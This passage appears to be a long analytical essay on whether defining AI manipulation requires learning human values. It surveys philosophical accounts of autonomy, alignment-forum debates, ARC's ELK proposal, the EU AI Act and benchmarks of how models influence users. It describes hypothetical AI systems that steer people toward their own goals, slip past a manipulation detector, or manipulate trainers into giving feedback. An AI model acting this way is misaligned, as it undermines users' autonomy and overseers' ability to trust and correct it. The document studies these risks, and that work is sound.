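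This reply seems right, but it needs two standards: a thin one like Narayan's for judging whether a helper may overrule someone, and a richer one for judging whether she could use some help. Diana Meyers gives examples of help that respects both, from education programmes about female genital cutting. One invited women to explore their feelings about sexuality, and another invited them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. The women could then make up their own minds. But the people who design such programmes still hope the women will reach a certain conclusion, so whether a programme is manipulative depends on how it presents the alternatives.

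The thin standard also has limits. A patient with anorexia may refuse food calmly and coherently, so some bioethicists conclude that doctors have to consider what she values as well as how she reasons. Others defend a procedural account even in this case.

### What a helper would need to know

The accounts ask for quite different information about the person whose autonomy is at stake.

| Account | What an outside helper would have to know | Kind of value dependence |
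|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she is wholeheartedly behind the desire she acts on | Personal values |
| Dworkin | Whether she can question her desires, and what has influenced her reflection | A designer's standard or shared judgement about acceptable influence |
| Christman | How she came by the motive, and whether she would reject it if she knew | Personal values, plus a standard for undistorted reflection |
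| Mele | What she valued before, and whether someone changed it radically without her consent | Her earlier personal values, plus a definition of manipulation |
| Benson's later account | Whether she regards herself as competent to answer for what she does | A designer's standard of self-worth |
| Hill and Stoljar | What she wants, and whether servility or an oppressive norm lies behind it | Shared judgement, or a designer's standard where people disagree |
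| Babbitt | What is objectively in her interest | Close to a full value model |
| Oshana | Who controls her money, movements and family life | Shared judgement about what is important, plus a minimum set by the designer |

Oshana's account requires the least knowledge of anyone's mind. A helper could find out whether a woman may travel alone without asking whether she wants to. But under this account, a system could make Tom ambitious without violating his autonomy, as long as it left him in charge of his affairs, so the account can't replace a rule against manipulation.

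Christman's test takes into account what happened to Tom, and its result depends on his own judgment of it. The helper has to know how Tom would react, a fact about one person and one motive, which is much less than knowing what is good for him. But someone other than Tom has to set the standard for undistorted reflection. That standard will be least controversial for drugs and torture, and most controversial for schools, churches and advertising. The test also requires an existing motive to accept or reject, and Armstrong's billionaire doesn't have one when he asks what makes a charity good.

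## Influence on values that are not yet settled

Most of the definitions so far compare an influence with what a person already values, but the current values of Armstrong's billionaire don't determine whether he would prefer hospitals or animal shelters. This case strengthens the objection to agency-protecting goals, but it is also a problem for people who raise that objection, because an AI system can't learn which charity he would value more if there is no fact about this yet. Value learning therefore wouldn't tell the system how to advise him either.

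Steven Byrnes goes further in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, arguing that the everyday idea of manipulation is deeply confused and that AI systems will have less use for it as they get better at predicting people.

### Why Byrnes thinks manipulation is a confused idea

The "ontology" in Byrnes's title is the set of basic concepts people use to understand behaviour. We often treat our own feelings as properties of things, as when we call nappies disgusting. Byrnes thinks we do the same with surprise. Other people surprise us, so we see them as unpredictable in themselves and not just hard for us to predict. When someone's unpredictable behaviour reliably leads to a certain result, we say she wants it. For example, we can foresee that a coffee drinker will take a sip without knowing exactly how she will move her hand.

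When we don't know what caused a person's want, we treat it as uncaused and call the actions that follow from it free. If we discover a cause, the want seems less like the person's own. For instance, someone who learns that his empty stomach is releasing a hormone that makes him hungry may feel a little like the hormone's puppet.

Byrnes thinks we recognise manipulation by tracing an action back to the person whose free will seems to have started it. If Bob lies to Lena about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the action past her to Bob. But Bob's wish has causes too, and nothing in science corresponds to an uncaused will.

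According to Byrnes, people tend to call an influence "counsel" if it seems good to them and "manipulation" if it seems bad. This fits the picture of free will, because we count the motives we are happy with as part of ourselves and see the others as urges that overpower us. He adds that people should ideally judge an influence before it happens, since someone who has been brainwashed will be very happy with the result.

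Byrnes expects increasingly capable AI systems to see people much as a person balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks. She doesn't ask whether she is letting them make up their own minds. If a system can predict how anything it might say will affect our deepest wishes, there is no obvious place to draw a line between our will and its influence.

People keep thinking in terms of free will even when they know better, so perhaps an AI system could too. Byrnes compares this to the impression that the moon follows us when we walk at night. A NASA engineer can have that impression and still calculate orbits correctly, because she doesn't use it at work. But Byrnes worries that an AI system would likewise plan its conversations using an accurate model of people, without using the idea of manipulation. People who learn to influence others already tend to call this inspiration or leadership. A system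 with a strong goal and a desire not to manipulate might therefore gradually shift society's norms towards its goal and regard this as helpful counsel.

Byrnes's current guess is that manipulation, corrigibility and empowerment have no precise definitions, or none that would be useful for alignment.

Prediction seems to undermine the distinction less than Byrnes suggests. A chess teacher may know exactly which trap a beginner will fall into. She can warn him about it or set it for him, and these remain different however well she predicts his moves. But she can't explain the difference by saying that his moves have no causes. Byrnes's worry about motivation is harder to answer, since a system could recognise the difference without being motivated to act on it. But that is a problem with building the system, and a perfect definition wouldn't solve it.

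### Doing without free will

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader described deception without mentioning free will. In the reader's example, a person and an AI system have different preferences. The system tells her falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her incorrect beliefs, and she acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the system's preferences instead of her own.

Byrnes answered that a lifetime of thinking in terms of free will still affects the concept, even though a particular example may not mention it. He said he had discussed free will mainly to make readers open to the possibility that no definition exists. He is confident that socks are real even though he can't define one mathematically, but he doesn't think we should be equally confident about manipulation. His main evidence is that none of the definitions he could find or think of solved his problem.

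The reader was right that deception doesn't depend on an uncaused will. But in that description, the victim already has preferences, and her false beliefs lead her to act against them. A fundraiser who shows the billionaire round a children's ward may not give him any false beliefs, and the billionaire has no preference between charities that the visit could lead him to act against.

Harms thought that Byrnes was rejecting useful concepts along with the flawed ones. Engineers say that a system controls for something if it works to reduce the gap between the actual state and a target, as a thermostat does with temperature. Harms suggested that "wanting" can be based on this idea, and that we could still ask what caused the system to have its target. He thought that, with a little work, we could keep much of our ordinary way of describing agents, and that concepts like corrigibility would still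 be coherent.

Byrnes agreed that a confused idea may be close to a precise one that captures many of its connotations, but he saw no point in arguing about whether the precise idea is what people "really" meant. He noted that the philosopher Daniel Dennett published a defence of free will in 1984 and added a preface in 2015 saying that perhaps he should have abandoned the term.

The two therefore disagree less than they first appear to. But fixing the definition of wanting doesn't fix the definition of manipulation. A thermostat controls for its set temperature just as well after a burglar has changed the setting. Byrnes makes a similar point about "Vingean agency", which defines an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. If an AI system brainwashed him into wanting paperclips and he then made clever plans to produce them, he would still be an agent in this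 sense.

Another reader proposed judging influence by evolutionary fitness, which doesn't depend on what anyone currently wants. Persuasion would then be counsel if it is good for the person persuaded, and manipulation if it is good for the persuader but bad for the person persuaded, where "good" means helping to pass on one's genes. This does give an answer for the billionaire, but it strangely implies that a paid fundraiser who gave him honest reasons to leave his fortune to a hospital instead of his grandnephews would have manipulated him.

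### Wentworth's argument from how intelligence works

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied with an argument that a natural notion of non-manipulation probably exists, even if nobody has found it.

1. A general intelligence solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself, which may split it again.
2. One part could often reach its own subgoal more efficiently by overwriting the subgoals of other parts.
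3. If the parts kept doing this, the whole system could not solve anything complicated.
4. So a general intelligence built in this way must have some means of stopping its parts from manipulating one another.

Wentworth guessed that there is one natural way to do this and that human minds may already use it. He admitted that his argument was "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't describe what the parts refrain from doing.

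Byrnes tested the idea on someone who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater because she wants to look nice in it. The dryer's hottest setting would dry the sweater in time but shrink it. Byrnes thinks minds aren't divided into separate parts, so there is no part working only on drying that could simply delete the goal of looking nice. She concentrates on the dryer as she might concentrate on one corner of a large painting, while the rest stays at the back of her mind.

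Wentworth said that deleting the goal wouldn't help dry the sweater. The real danger, he said, is that drying it takes attention away from everything else, and people do get so caught up in a subgoal that they forget what it was for. Byrnes accepted this, but pointed out that people later notice the ruined sweater and learn from it. The only lesson he drew for AI was that the system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, drop ideas that would bother her, and learn from its mistakes. He thinks many researchers already treat this as the default plan.

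Wentworth's point may not depend on a person having separate parts. As another reader observed, someone who has to buy food might influence her later self by setting a reminder, but she wouldn't seriously consider making herself vomit so that she would be hungrier in the shop and buy more.

Even if minds do solve this problem, their solution might not help the billionaire. Drying the sweater was only a means to looking nice, so the drying part should not take over, and the larger goal determines how much influence each part should have. The billionaire and his fundraiser aren't parts of one mind with a common goal, and the billionaire has not yet formed the goal that would determine how much the fundraiser may influence him. Wentworth's argument supports the existence of a natural notion of respecting existing goals, but it doesn't support extending that notion to goals someone is still forming.

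### What someone would conclude after ideal reflection

An adviser could look to the values the billionaire would eventually form. On this approach, an AI system counsels someone if it moves her towards the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. This resembles coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI system should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

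Byrnes thinks this approach is worth considering but has doubts. With infinite time to think, a person might go mad. Some people might not reach true beliefs by reflecting, and we might not like the results. A system that served someone's eventual conclusions might also resist her corrections today. He also asks whether this is still a definition of manipulation or a different target, closer to ambitious value learning.

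Predicting the billionaire's final conclusions looks much closer to value learning, because a system that could do this would have something close to a full model of his values.

There may also be more than one set of conclusions he could reach on reflection. Suppose his sympathy for whichever group he visits first, hospital patients or shelter animals, affects how he sees every charity afterwards. Even after years of careful reflection, his values could differ depending on which visit came first. His adviser can't use the definition to decide which visit to arrange.

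One reader suggested relying on consent given in advance, as when people agree to therapy or life coaching. Another replied that some clients later feel their therapist manipulated them, because consenting to be changed involves predicting that one's future self will find the change beneficial. He also doubted that people's contradictory desires have any coherent extrapolation.

### Trusting one's later opinions

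Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, looks at how people regard their own future opinions. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he starts from a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed, which says that a rational person trusts what she will later believe. For any claim X,

P(X | my later probability for X is *p*) = *p*.

If she learned that she would later be 80% confident of X, she would become 80% confident now. Her present confidence must therefore equal the average of the confidence levels she might have later, weighted by how likely each is.

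Suppose the billionaire is 50% confident that hospitals do more good than animal shelters. He expects an evening with an independent expert to leave him either 80% or 20% confident, with equal probability. The average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which matches his current confidence, so he can trust the opinion he ends up with. But he expects an evening with a hospital's fundraiser to leave him 90% confident whatever the truth is. If he trusted that later opinion, he would already be 90% confident. Since he isn't, he has a reason to avoid the fundraiser or discount what he hears.

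This test is promising because a person can apply it before making up their mind. Demski also extends trust from beliefs to judgements about how good something is, and to decisions. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the desire it would produce.

The principle has exceptions, because people forget what they had for lunch and judge badly when drunk, exhausted or dreaming. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, amends it for lost information. Roughly, you should believe what you expect your later self would believe if she also had your current evidence. This deals with forgetting, but a drunk person who remembers everything may still judge badly. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, treats van Fraassen's principle as one about learning and other favourable changes. He adds a separate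 principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes, but someone still has to decide which changes are favourable.

Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if we ought to trust it, whether or not we do. He makes this distinction because an AI system that tried to maximise people's trust would probably exploit flaws in how they decide what to trust.

Demski wants AI systems to reason about their own training in the same way. Suppose a system trusts all its future beliefs, including those its trainers will give it. If it predicts that they will say on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. But it would also trust feedback that it had manipulated its trainers into giving. He therefore wants it to trust only legitimate feedback, which excludes feedback obtained by manipulation.

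That makes the account circular as a definition of manipulation, much like Dworkin's account of autonomy. *Legitimate Deliberation* lists "What counts as manipulating a human?" among the questions a theory of legitimacy must answer. It also lists dozens of features that can make reasoning more trustworthy, such as logical validity, the absence of a motive to reach a particular conclusion, and a chance for others to object.

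Demski believes legitimacy is complex in the same way human values are. He treats this as a practical assumption and remains open to a simple theory. For now, he would have AI systems learn about legitimacy with people's help, improving gradually from a good enough start. He warns, however, that overlooking some methods of manipulation could easily be catastrophic. A commenter added that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead them to different final values. Byrnes found "legitimate" a more helpful word than "not manipulating", but thought it described a complex mix of desires rather than a precise concept.

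Demski's admission is less damaging than it sounds, because legitimacy might be as hard to learn as human values without being the same thing. We can know that a drunk man is in no state to choose a charity without knowing which one he should choose. This requires shared judgement about good thinking, but not a full model of his values. People don't always share that judgement. They may agree that drink impairs thinking but disagree about whether a month at a religious retreat would make the billionaire's judgement better or worse.

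### Averaging over possible futures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, proposed a way to avoid manipulation without asking an AI system to recognise it. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about getting AI systems to answer honestly when people ask what the systems know. In an appendix, ARC considers how such honesty could guide a powerful system towards goals that people don't yet understand.

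A person looks at possible versions of herself one day from now and picks the one whose judgement she would most like to rely on. She might avoid a version who had missed a meal. The chosen version then picks a later one, and so on for many steps. The AI system predicts each choice and takes whichever action the last version likes best. ARC doesn't claim that this is sure to end well, but says the risk is much the same as in ordinary life, where people's daily choices already affect who they will be tomorrow.

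The weak point is an influence that nobody notices. ARC's example is a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. Each version of her along the way seems healthy and sensible, and the last one approves of the advertisement.

ARC's answer relies on such influences being rare unless someone selects them carefully. A commenter on Byrnes's essay explained, with low confidence, how this might work. For each action the system could take, we consider what the person's distant future self would think if the system took that action. The system shows her the advertisement only if these future selves, taken together, approve. Most of them never saw the advertisement. They can ask the system what would happen if it showed the advertisement,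 learn that the world would fill up with paperclips, and object.

The commenter also considered a system that can change how much someone cares about cats compared with dogs. In the example, she starts at 0 on a scale where higher numbers mean caring more about cats. Her first experience moves her up or down by ½, the next by ¼, the next by ⅛, and so on. The system could bring her close to 1 by choosing only experiences that favour cats, or close to −1 by choosing only those that favour dogs. But if all sequences count equally, her future selves are at ¾, ¼, −¼ and −¾ after two experiences, and in the long run they spread evenly between −1 and 1. Their average is 0, so most reasonable ways of combining them leave her view at 0.

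Suppose a single powerful experience would move her by 1 towards cats, and nothing would move her towards dogs. If the outcomes with and without the experience are weighted equally, she moves by ½ towards cats. The commenter thought the weights might also depend on how complicated it would be to arrange the experience or to shield her from it.

This is a real advance for the symmetric experiences, because the system can't use its choice of experiences to steer her and nobody has to say whether cats matter more than dogs. With the single experience, the answer depends on how someone sets the weights. If the list of actions included three ways of having the experience and one way of avoiding it, weighting them equally would move her by ¾. The measure of power that counted goals had the same problem with blends of tea. The designer or the person herself must set standards for the weights and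 for which future selves to leave out, since the commenter would ignore those with crazy beliefs or clearly unacceptable histories.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* doesn't present its scheme as fully precise or necessarily desirable. The commenter guessed that the scheme would produce garbage if people used it alone with extremely intelligent systems. He thought it might still be good enough in practice, because people could hand the judgement over to a well-aligned AI system before systems became that intelligent.

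### Choosing among a person's changing preferences

ARC's scheme combines the opinions of many possible selves, while ideal reflection relies on one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that make this choice in different ways. Their model assumes that we know exactly what a person would prefer in every state of mind she might have, so it shows what remains undecided after value learning has succeeded.

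At each step, the world is in a state *s* and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI system takes an action *a*, which can change both. A reward function R_θ scores the step as she would judge it in state θ. The usual models have one fixed reward function, but here the same step can get different scores in different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state she could reach.

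Bob, who hates conspiracy theories until the system converts him, is in such a situation. So is Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob, because his later enjoyment outweighs his first reaction |
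| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step, because only the convert's opinion counts |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Prevents later changes of mind, and pushes Derek into a life he will hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had if the system did nothing | Can't help people improve on how they would have developed, and still pushes Derek |
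| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how her judgement develops | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person's at present, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward harmful influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | The one that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
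| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

Some existing systems have objectives roughly like these. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Chatbots learn partly from people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to optimising final reward and may encourage flattery.

Initial reward can lead to manipulation even though the system gains nothing directly by changing someone's mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers by chance. Asking him regularly about his preferences wouldn't necessarily help, because the converted Bob would say that he wants to stay as he is.

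The system's planning horizon also matters, but no horizon is safe in general. A system that looks only one step ahead may show people clickbait, which gets their attention now but loses their trust later. A system that looks further ahead avoids the clickbait but has time to gain reward from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people with two possible states of mind, where the change can't be undone. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the person's average score after it would exceed the best average possible without it.

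ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids deciding which influence is legitimate. It allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ that she could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total score as she would judge it in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no alternative could improve on for one state of mind without making things worse for another. The condition has the same form as Turner's non-obstruction, except that the goals are now those that the person could come to have. It protects Bob, but it also forbids violin lessons for the child who hates the first one. A single state of mind can veto a policy, however foolish it is or however unlikely she is to reach it.

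Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to which policy is best when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences to serve. Most of us can tell the violin lessons from Bob's conversion because we know something about music and conspiracy theories that isn't in the numbers. A value learner that knew every score would still lack this knowledge, unless its designers gave it a standard for choosing between Bob's two sets of preferences.

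## Whether depending on values means having to learn them

The last step of the objection goes from "the definition depends on values" to "the AI system must learn values". This doesn't follow automatically, because people often carry out instructions that depend on facts they have never studied. A solicitor whose client left his house to "my eldest child" has to find out who that is, but she can do so from a few birth certificates without learning anything else about the family. *The Pointers Problem* describes how an AI system could similarly have the goal of cooperating with people without yet knowing much about them, and how that goal could be much simpler than theirs.

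If what counts as manipulating Maya depends on what matters to her, somebody still has to find out what matters to her. The designers could do it before they release her assistant, Maya could tell the assistant, or the assistant could work it out. *The Pointers Problem* also warns that goals which only point at what people want create their own manipulation problems. For example, an assistant told to serve whatever Maya wants could make its job easier by changing what she wants.

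### Rules written in advance

Legislators and companies have already written rules against manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
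- they therefore take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and
- this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Whether Maya would otherwise have retrained is a hard question, but it is about cause and effect. Applying "informed decision" and "significant harm" relies on shared judgement. Nobody knows every fact about a career, so a regulator has to decide which facts a reasonable person would want before choosing it. The regulator also has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as significant. The harm condition also leaves out much of what most people call manipulation. If a chatbot flattered Lena into lending someone her car and she got it back undamaged that evening, it probably wouldn't break this rule.

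In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission tells regulators to assess harm case by case, considering how severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the victims are. It also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

The ban doesn't require an AI system to know what harm is, because regulators and courts apply it. But a company that wants to obey it has to give its system something to follow during a conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now often use such documents to generate training data.

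The 2025 versions of the Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses people's rational agency, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It also includes a rule of thumb, much like the question Christiano would ask his AI system, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them.

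"Relevant" and "weakness" are the words that brought values into the philosophers' definitions. The companies fixed the wording in advance, but the model has to apply it. It can follow a rule against raising the same drawback more than twice just by counting. But to follow a rule against concealing relevant facts, Maya's assistant has to recognise that evening work matters to a mother of young children and that the colour of the staffroom doesn't. It has probably picked this up from human writing. When it uses that knowledge to decide what to tell her, it acts on an estimate of what people generally consider important, so it is doing a small amount of value learning.

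Rules that can be checked just by counting avoid even this, but they leave gaps. An assistant limited to two mentions of pay can use both and then talk about mortgages. Soares and colleagues expected a system with an incentive to manipulate people to search for such gaps. A company therefore has to choose between precise rules that its system can get around and broader rules that the system has to interpret.

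### Asking the person

Seth Herd, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, would let the people being influenced decide what counts as manipulation. In the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he suggests telling an AI system not to influence you in ways you would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases for you to settle. He agrees with Byrnes that no sharp line separates manipulation from help. He doesn't expect his method to give people the future they would like best, but he thinks it could give them one they like a lot.

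If Maya's assistant asks whether she wants to hear more about pay, it uses her personal values, but she supplies them one answer at a time. But the assistant can't ask about every sentence, or she would stop reading the questions. It therefore has to predict which of its plans she might object to, which requires learning a little about how she likes people to treat her.

Another commenter objected with the example of a very capable system that follows Herd's rule but also wants a future full of pretty pink ponies. The system would talk to people in whatever way led to the most ponies, as long as they wouldn't call it manipulation at the time. The commenter expected this to look like severe manipulation from the outside, even though someone inside the conversation wouldn't agree.

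Herd answered that an honest system would have to admit to presenting possible futures in ways that made ponies look good. The person could then tell it to stop. If they heard the admission and didn't mind, a future with many ponies was probably one they would be happy with.

The commenter said they would switch such a system off, but doubted they would get the chance. The system could steer them away from asking the question or arrange for somebody else to ask it. It could also commit beforehand to a plan that would sound less worrying when described honestly. Herd thought this assumed the system would outwit itself. If it really wanted not to manipulate anyone, it would use its whole intelligence to notice manipulation instead of looking for ways around a detector. He admitted training a system to want this would be tricky.

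An example with invented numbers illustrates their disagreement. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 ways of talking to Maya about her career, of which 100 are manipulative, and she would recognise 95 of those. Herd's rule removes the 95, leaving 905 ways, 5 of them manipulative. An assistant that picked among these at random would manipulate her in about one conversation in 180. An assistant that wanted her to stay in accountancy would pick whichever worked best. If the five she can't recognise work best, it would manipulate her every time, even though her judgement is equally good in both cases.

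The pony example is therefore a serious objection to relying on Herd's rule alone. But it doesn't show that the system needs to know more about people's values, since a pony-loving system that understood Maya perfectly would be even better at finding those five conversations. The rule works if the system has no other aim it could serve by steering her. Farquhar and colleagues tried to ensure this by removing the reward for influence. In the commenter's realistic version of the example, the system aims for positive feedback instead of ponies, and current training methods could easily produce such a system.

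### Learning which influence people accept

To avoid repeatedly asking Maya, an assistant has to predict her answers. Christiano argued that predicting that someone would object to a lie requires much less accuracy than learning everything she values, and the same is true of manipulation. He considers a system that chooses actions by predicting how happy its overseer would say she was with each one. He expects more intelligent systems to predict this better, so designers should be able to see whether the method works long before systems become very powerful.

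Christiano sets aside the problem that a learned predictor may fail in unfamiliar situations, which he would address by training it on cases an adversary has chosen to fool it. Yudkowsky had a related worry that a system that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than people might behave in extreme ways once it became intelligent enough to reconsider the principle behind its behaviour. Christiano doesn't expect this, because he thinks corrigibility would affect how the system reasons rather than being a principle it could reconsider.

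Learning which decisions a person reserves for herself could take far less information than learning how she ranks every outcome. Suppose Maya faces ten yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to retrain, move house or have another child. Her answers can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A system designed to choose the best life for her might have to learn how she ranks all those combinations. If her ranking could take any form, this could require about 8,770 yes-or-no answers, because there are 1,024! possible rankings and log₂(1,024!) ≈ 8,769. A system designed to leave her own decisions to her would need only ten answers, one for each decision, to learn which she reserves for herself.

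The example exaggerates the difference, because Maya's ranking is unlikely to be arbitrary. If each matter counted for a fixed amount whatever she decided about the others, ten numbers would determine all 1,024 places in the ranking. Which matters she wants to decide for herself may also depend on circumstances. For example, she might want to decide about moving house unless she was ill or had already decided to retrain. If her answer about each matter could depend on what she had decided about the other nine, the system would need 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 answers instead of ten.

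Someone also has to divide Maya's life into ten matters, just as Heitzig and Potham's designers have to decide whether four blends of tea are one goal or four. And the assistant could know that she reserves the decision about retraining without knowing how it may talk to her about it. She might welcome blunt advice about her career but resent it about children. The assistant would need to learn this too, but it still wouldn't need to learn which career would be better for her.

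Byrnes considers a broader version, in which a system would learn to judge all kinds of interactions as people do. His worry about systems that gradually shift society's norms applies here too. If people got used to assistants that nag, an assistant that kept updating to match their standards would start to judge nagging acceptable.

One commenter suggested the system should evaluate whole possible futures, which would make it harder to excuse a cultural change by the standards that the change itself produced. Byrnes hopes a system with human-like scruples would notice that it was shifting people's standards and object, but he isn't sure. Using only today's standards would have the same drawback as using only Bob's original preferences, because people couldn't change their minds, even for good reasons, about which kinds of influence they accept.

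### Tests with invented users

In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues tested whether 25 language models support people's agency. They measured six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Each behaviour was tested with 500 messages from invented users. A language model wrote and rated 3,000 candidate messages per behaviour, and the researchers picked 500 varied ones from the best 2,000. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply by starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list.

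These deductions are the designers' standards expressed as numbers. In the tests of whether an assistant encourages learning, it loses seven points for giving a student the final answer and four for not asking guiding questions.

To test for value manipulation, Sturgeon and colleagues invented users with unusual values, such as a preference for palindromes, and had them choose between that value and an ordinary benefit such as money. An assistant does well if it accepts and acts on the unusual value, and badly if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit. With more familiar values, the tests might have measured the models' own moral views or safety filters instead.

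For example, a user might want to rent flat 343 instead of flat 350 because she likes palindromes, although it costs £100 more a month. She has told the assistant what she wants, so it doesn't have to infer it. Yet the models scored only 42.1% on average, which was the highest average for any of the six behaviours. In these tests, the assistant had already been given the user's value, so the difficulty was getting it to act on that value.

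The scoring depends on a judgement about what counts as steering. An assistant that mentions the extra £1,200 a year once, and then helps her rent the flat, has told her something useful, but if it mentions the cost in every paragraph, it is pushing her. Someone has to decide where informing becomes pushing. The tests also cover only a narrow kind of manipulation, in which the assistant argues against a stated value in a single reply, so they wouldn't detect a valet who had hidden half of the photo albums.

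Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's models and 52.0% for xAI's. Sturgeon and colleagues don't explain the low score. Perhaps training models to look after their users makes them resist both unusual preferences and making users' decisions for them. Anthropic's models scored highest at leaving important decisions to users, with 59.5%, while Meta's scored 30.3% and xAI's 17.8%. The study covered only five developers, though, so this pattern could be a coincidence.

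The two tests are also somewhat in tension. A model avoids value manipulation by doing what the user wants, however odd it seems. In the tests about important decisions, the user asks the model to decide for her, often saying that she is under stress, and the model scores well if it declines. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that nobody should rely on today's assistants to make a major decision after one message. That standard is reasonable, but a user who had Herd's rule in mind might complain that the assistant was ignoring how she wanted to be helped.

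The results for asking clarifying questions are more encouraging. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored under 10%, but the newest models scored between 62% and 81%. Newer models did worse on some other behaviours. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for maintaining social boundaries, for instance by declining to act as a user's boyfriend, whereas Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Christiano may be right that better models will predict people's objections more accurately, but they won't necessarily act on those predictions.

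Sturgeon and colleagues also recruited 468 people online to score 900 of the replies, with about five people scoring each. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On average, each person's agreement with the mean score of the others was only 0.320, while o3's agreement with the mean human score was 0.583.

This supports Christiano's claim that AI systems can learn people's judgements about influence, since o3 predicted the average judgement better than a typical person did. But it also suggests that people agree less about influence than the phrase "people's judgements" implies. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement may have come from people who hurried or didn't know the subject. The rest may reflect real differences in what people find acceptable. A model that matched the average perfectly would still be wrong about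 someone like Maya whenever her view was unusual.

### Evidence from real conversations

People do ask AI systems questions like Maya's. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations were requests for personal guidance. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that such conversations weaken people's control over their lives. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

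Sharma and colleagues say that a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it moves her towards inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or actions that don't fit her values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about which species live there, pressure her into caring less about the forest than she does, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. Whether it has done either of the last two depends on her personal values. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them even if it means well.

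A record of one conversation rarely shows someone's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, by looking at what people handed over to Claude. They compare this with the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she knows about her health, but disempowers her only if he doesn't act in what she considers her best interest.

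A small model removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, "none" means that the assistant helped a person clarify their own values, "moderate" includes cases where the assistant judged right and wrong for the person, and "severe" means that the person systematically left moral judgement to the assistant. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to someone they were attracted to. Claude wrote complete messages, with emojis and instructions about when to send them, and people appeared to use the messages almost unchanged.

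Sharma and colleagues asked which matters people should handle themselves, instead of asking what each person values. By their method, someone who has Claude write all her love letters has handed over something personal, which counts, while a programmer who has it write all her code has not, because the work is technical. Most people would probably agree with that distinction, but nobody asked the users. The method resembles taking the list of Maya's ten matters and using shared judgement to fill in the answers.

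Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe potential to distort beliefs, as when Claude confirmed that someone was the victim of a conspiracy, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary of the study, describes severe disempowerment as influence so extensive that it fundamentally compromises someone's autonomous judgement. That definition doesn't mention authentic values, but it needs a standard for how much influence is too much.

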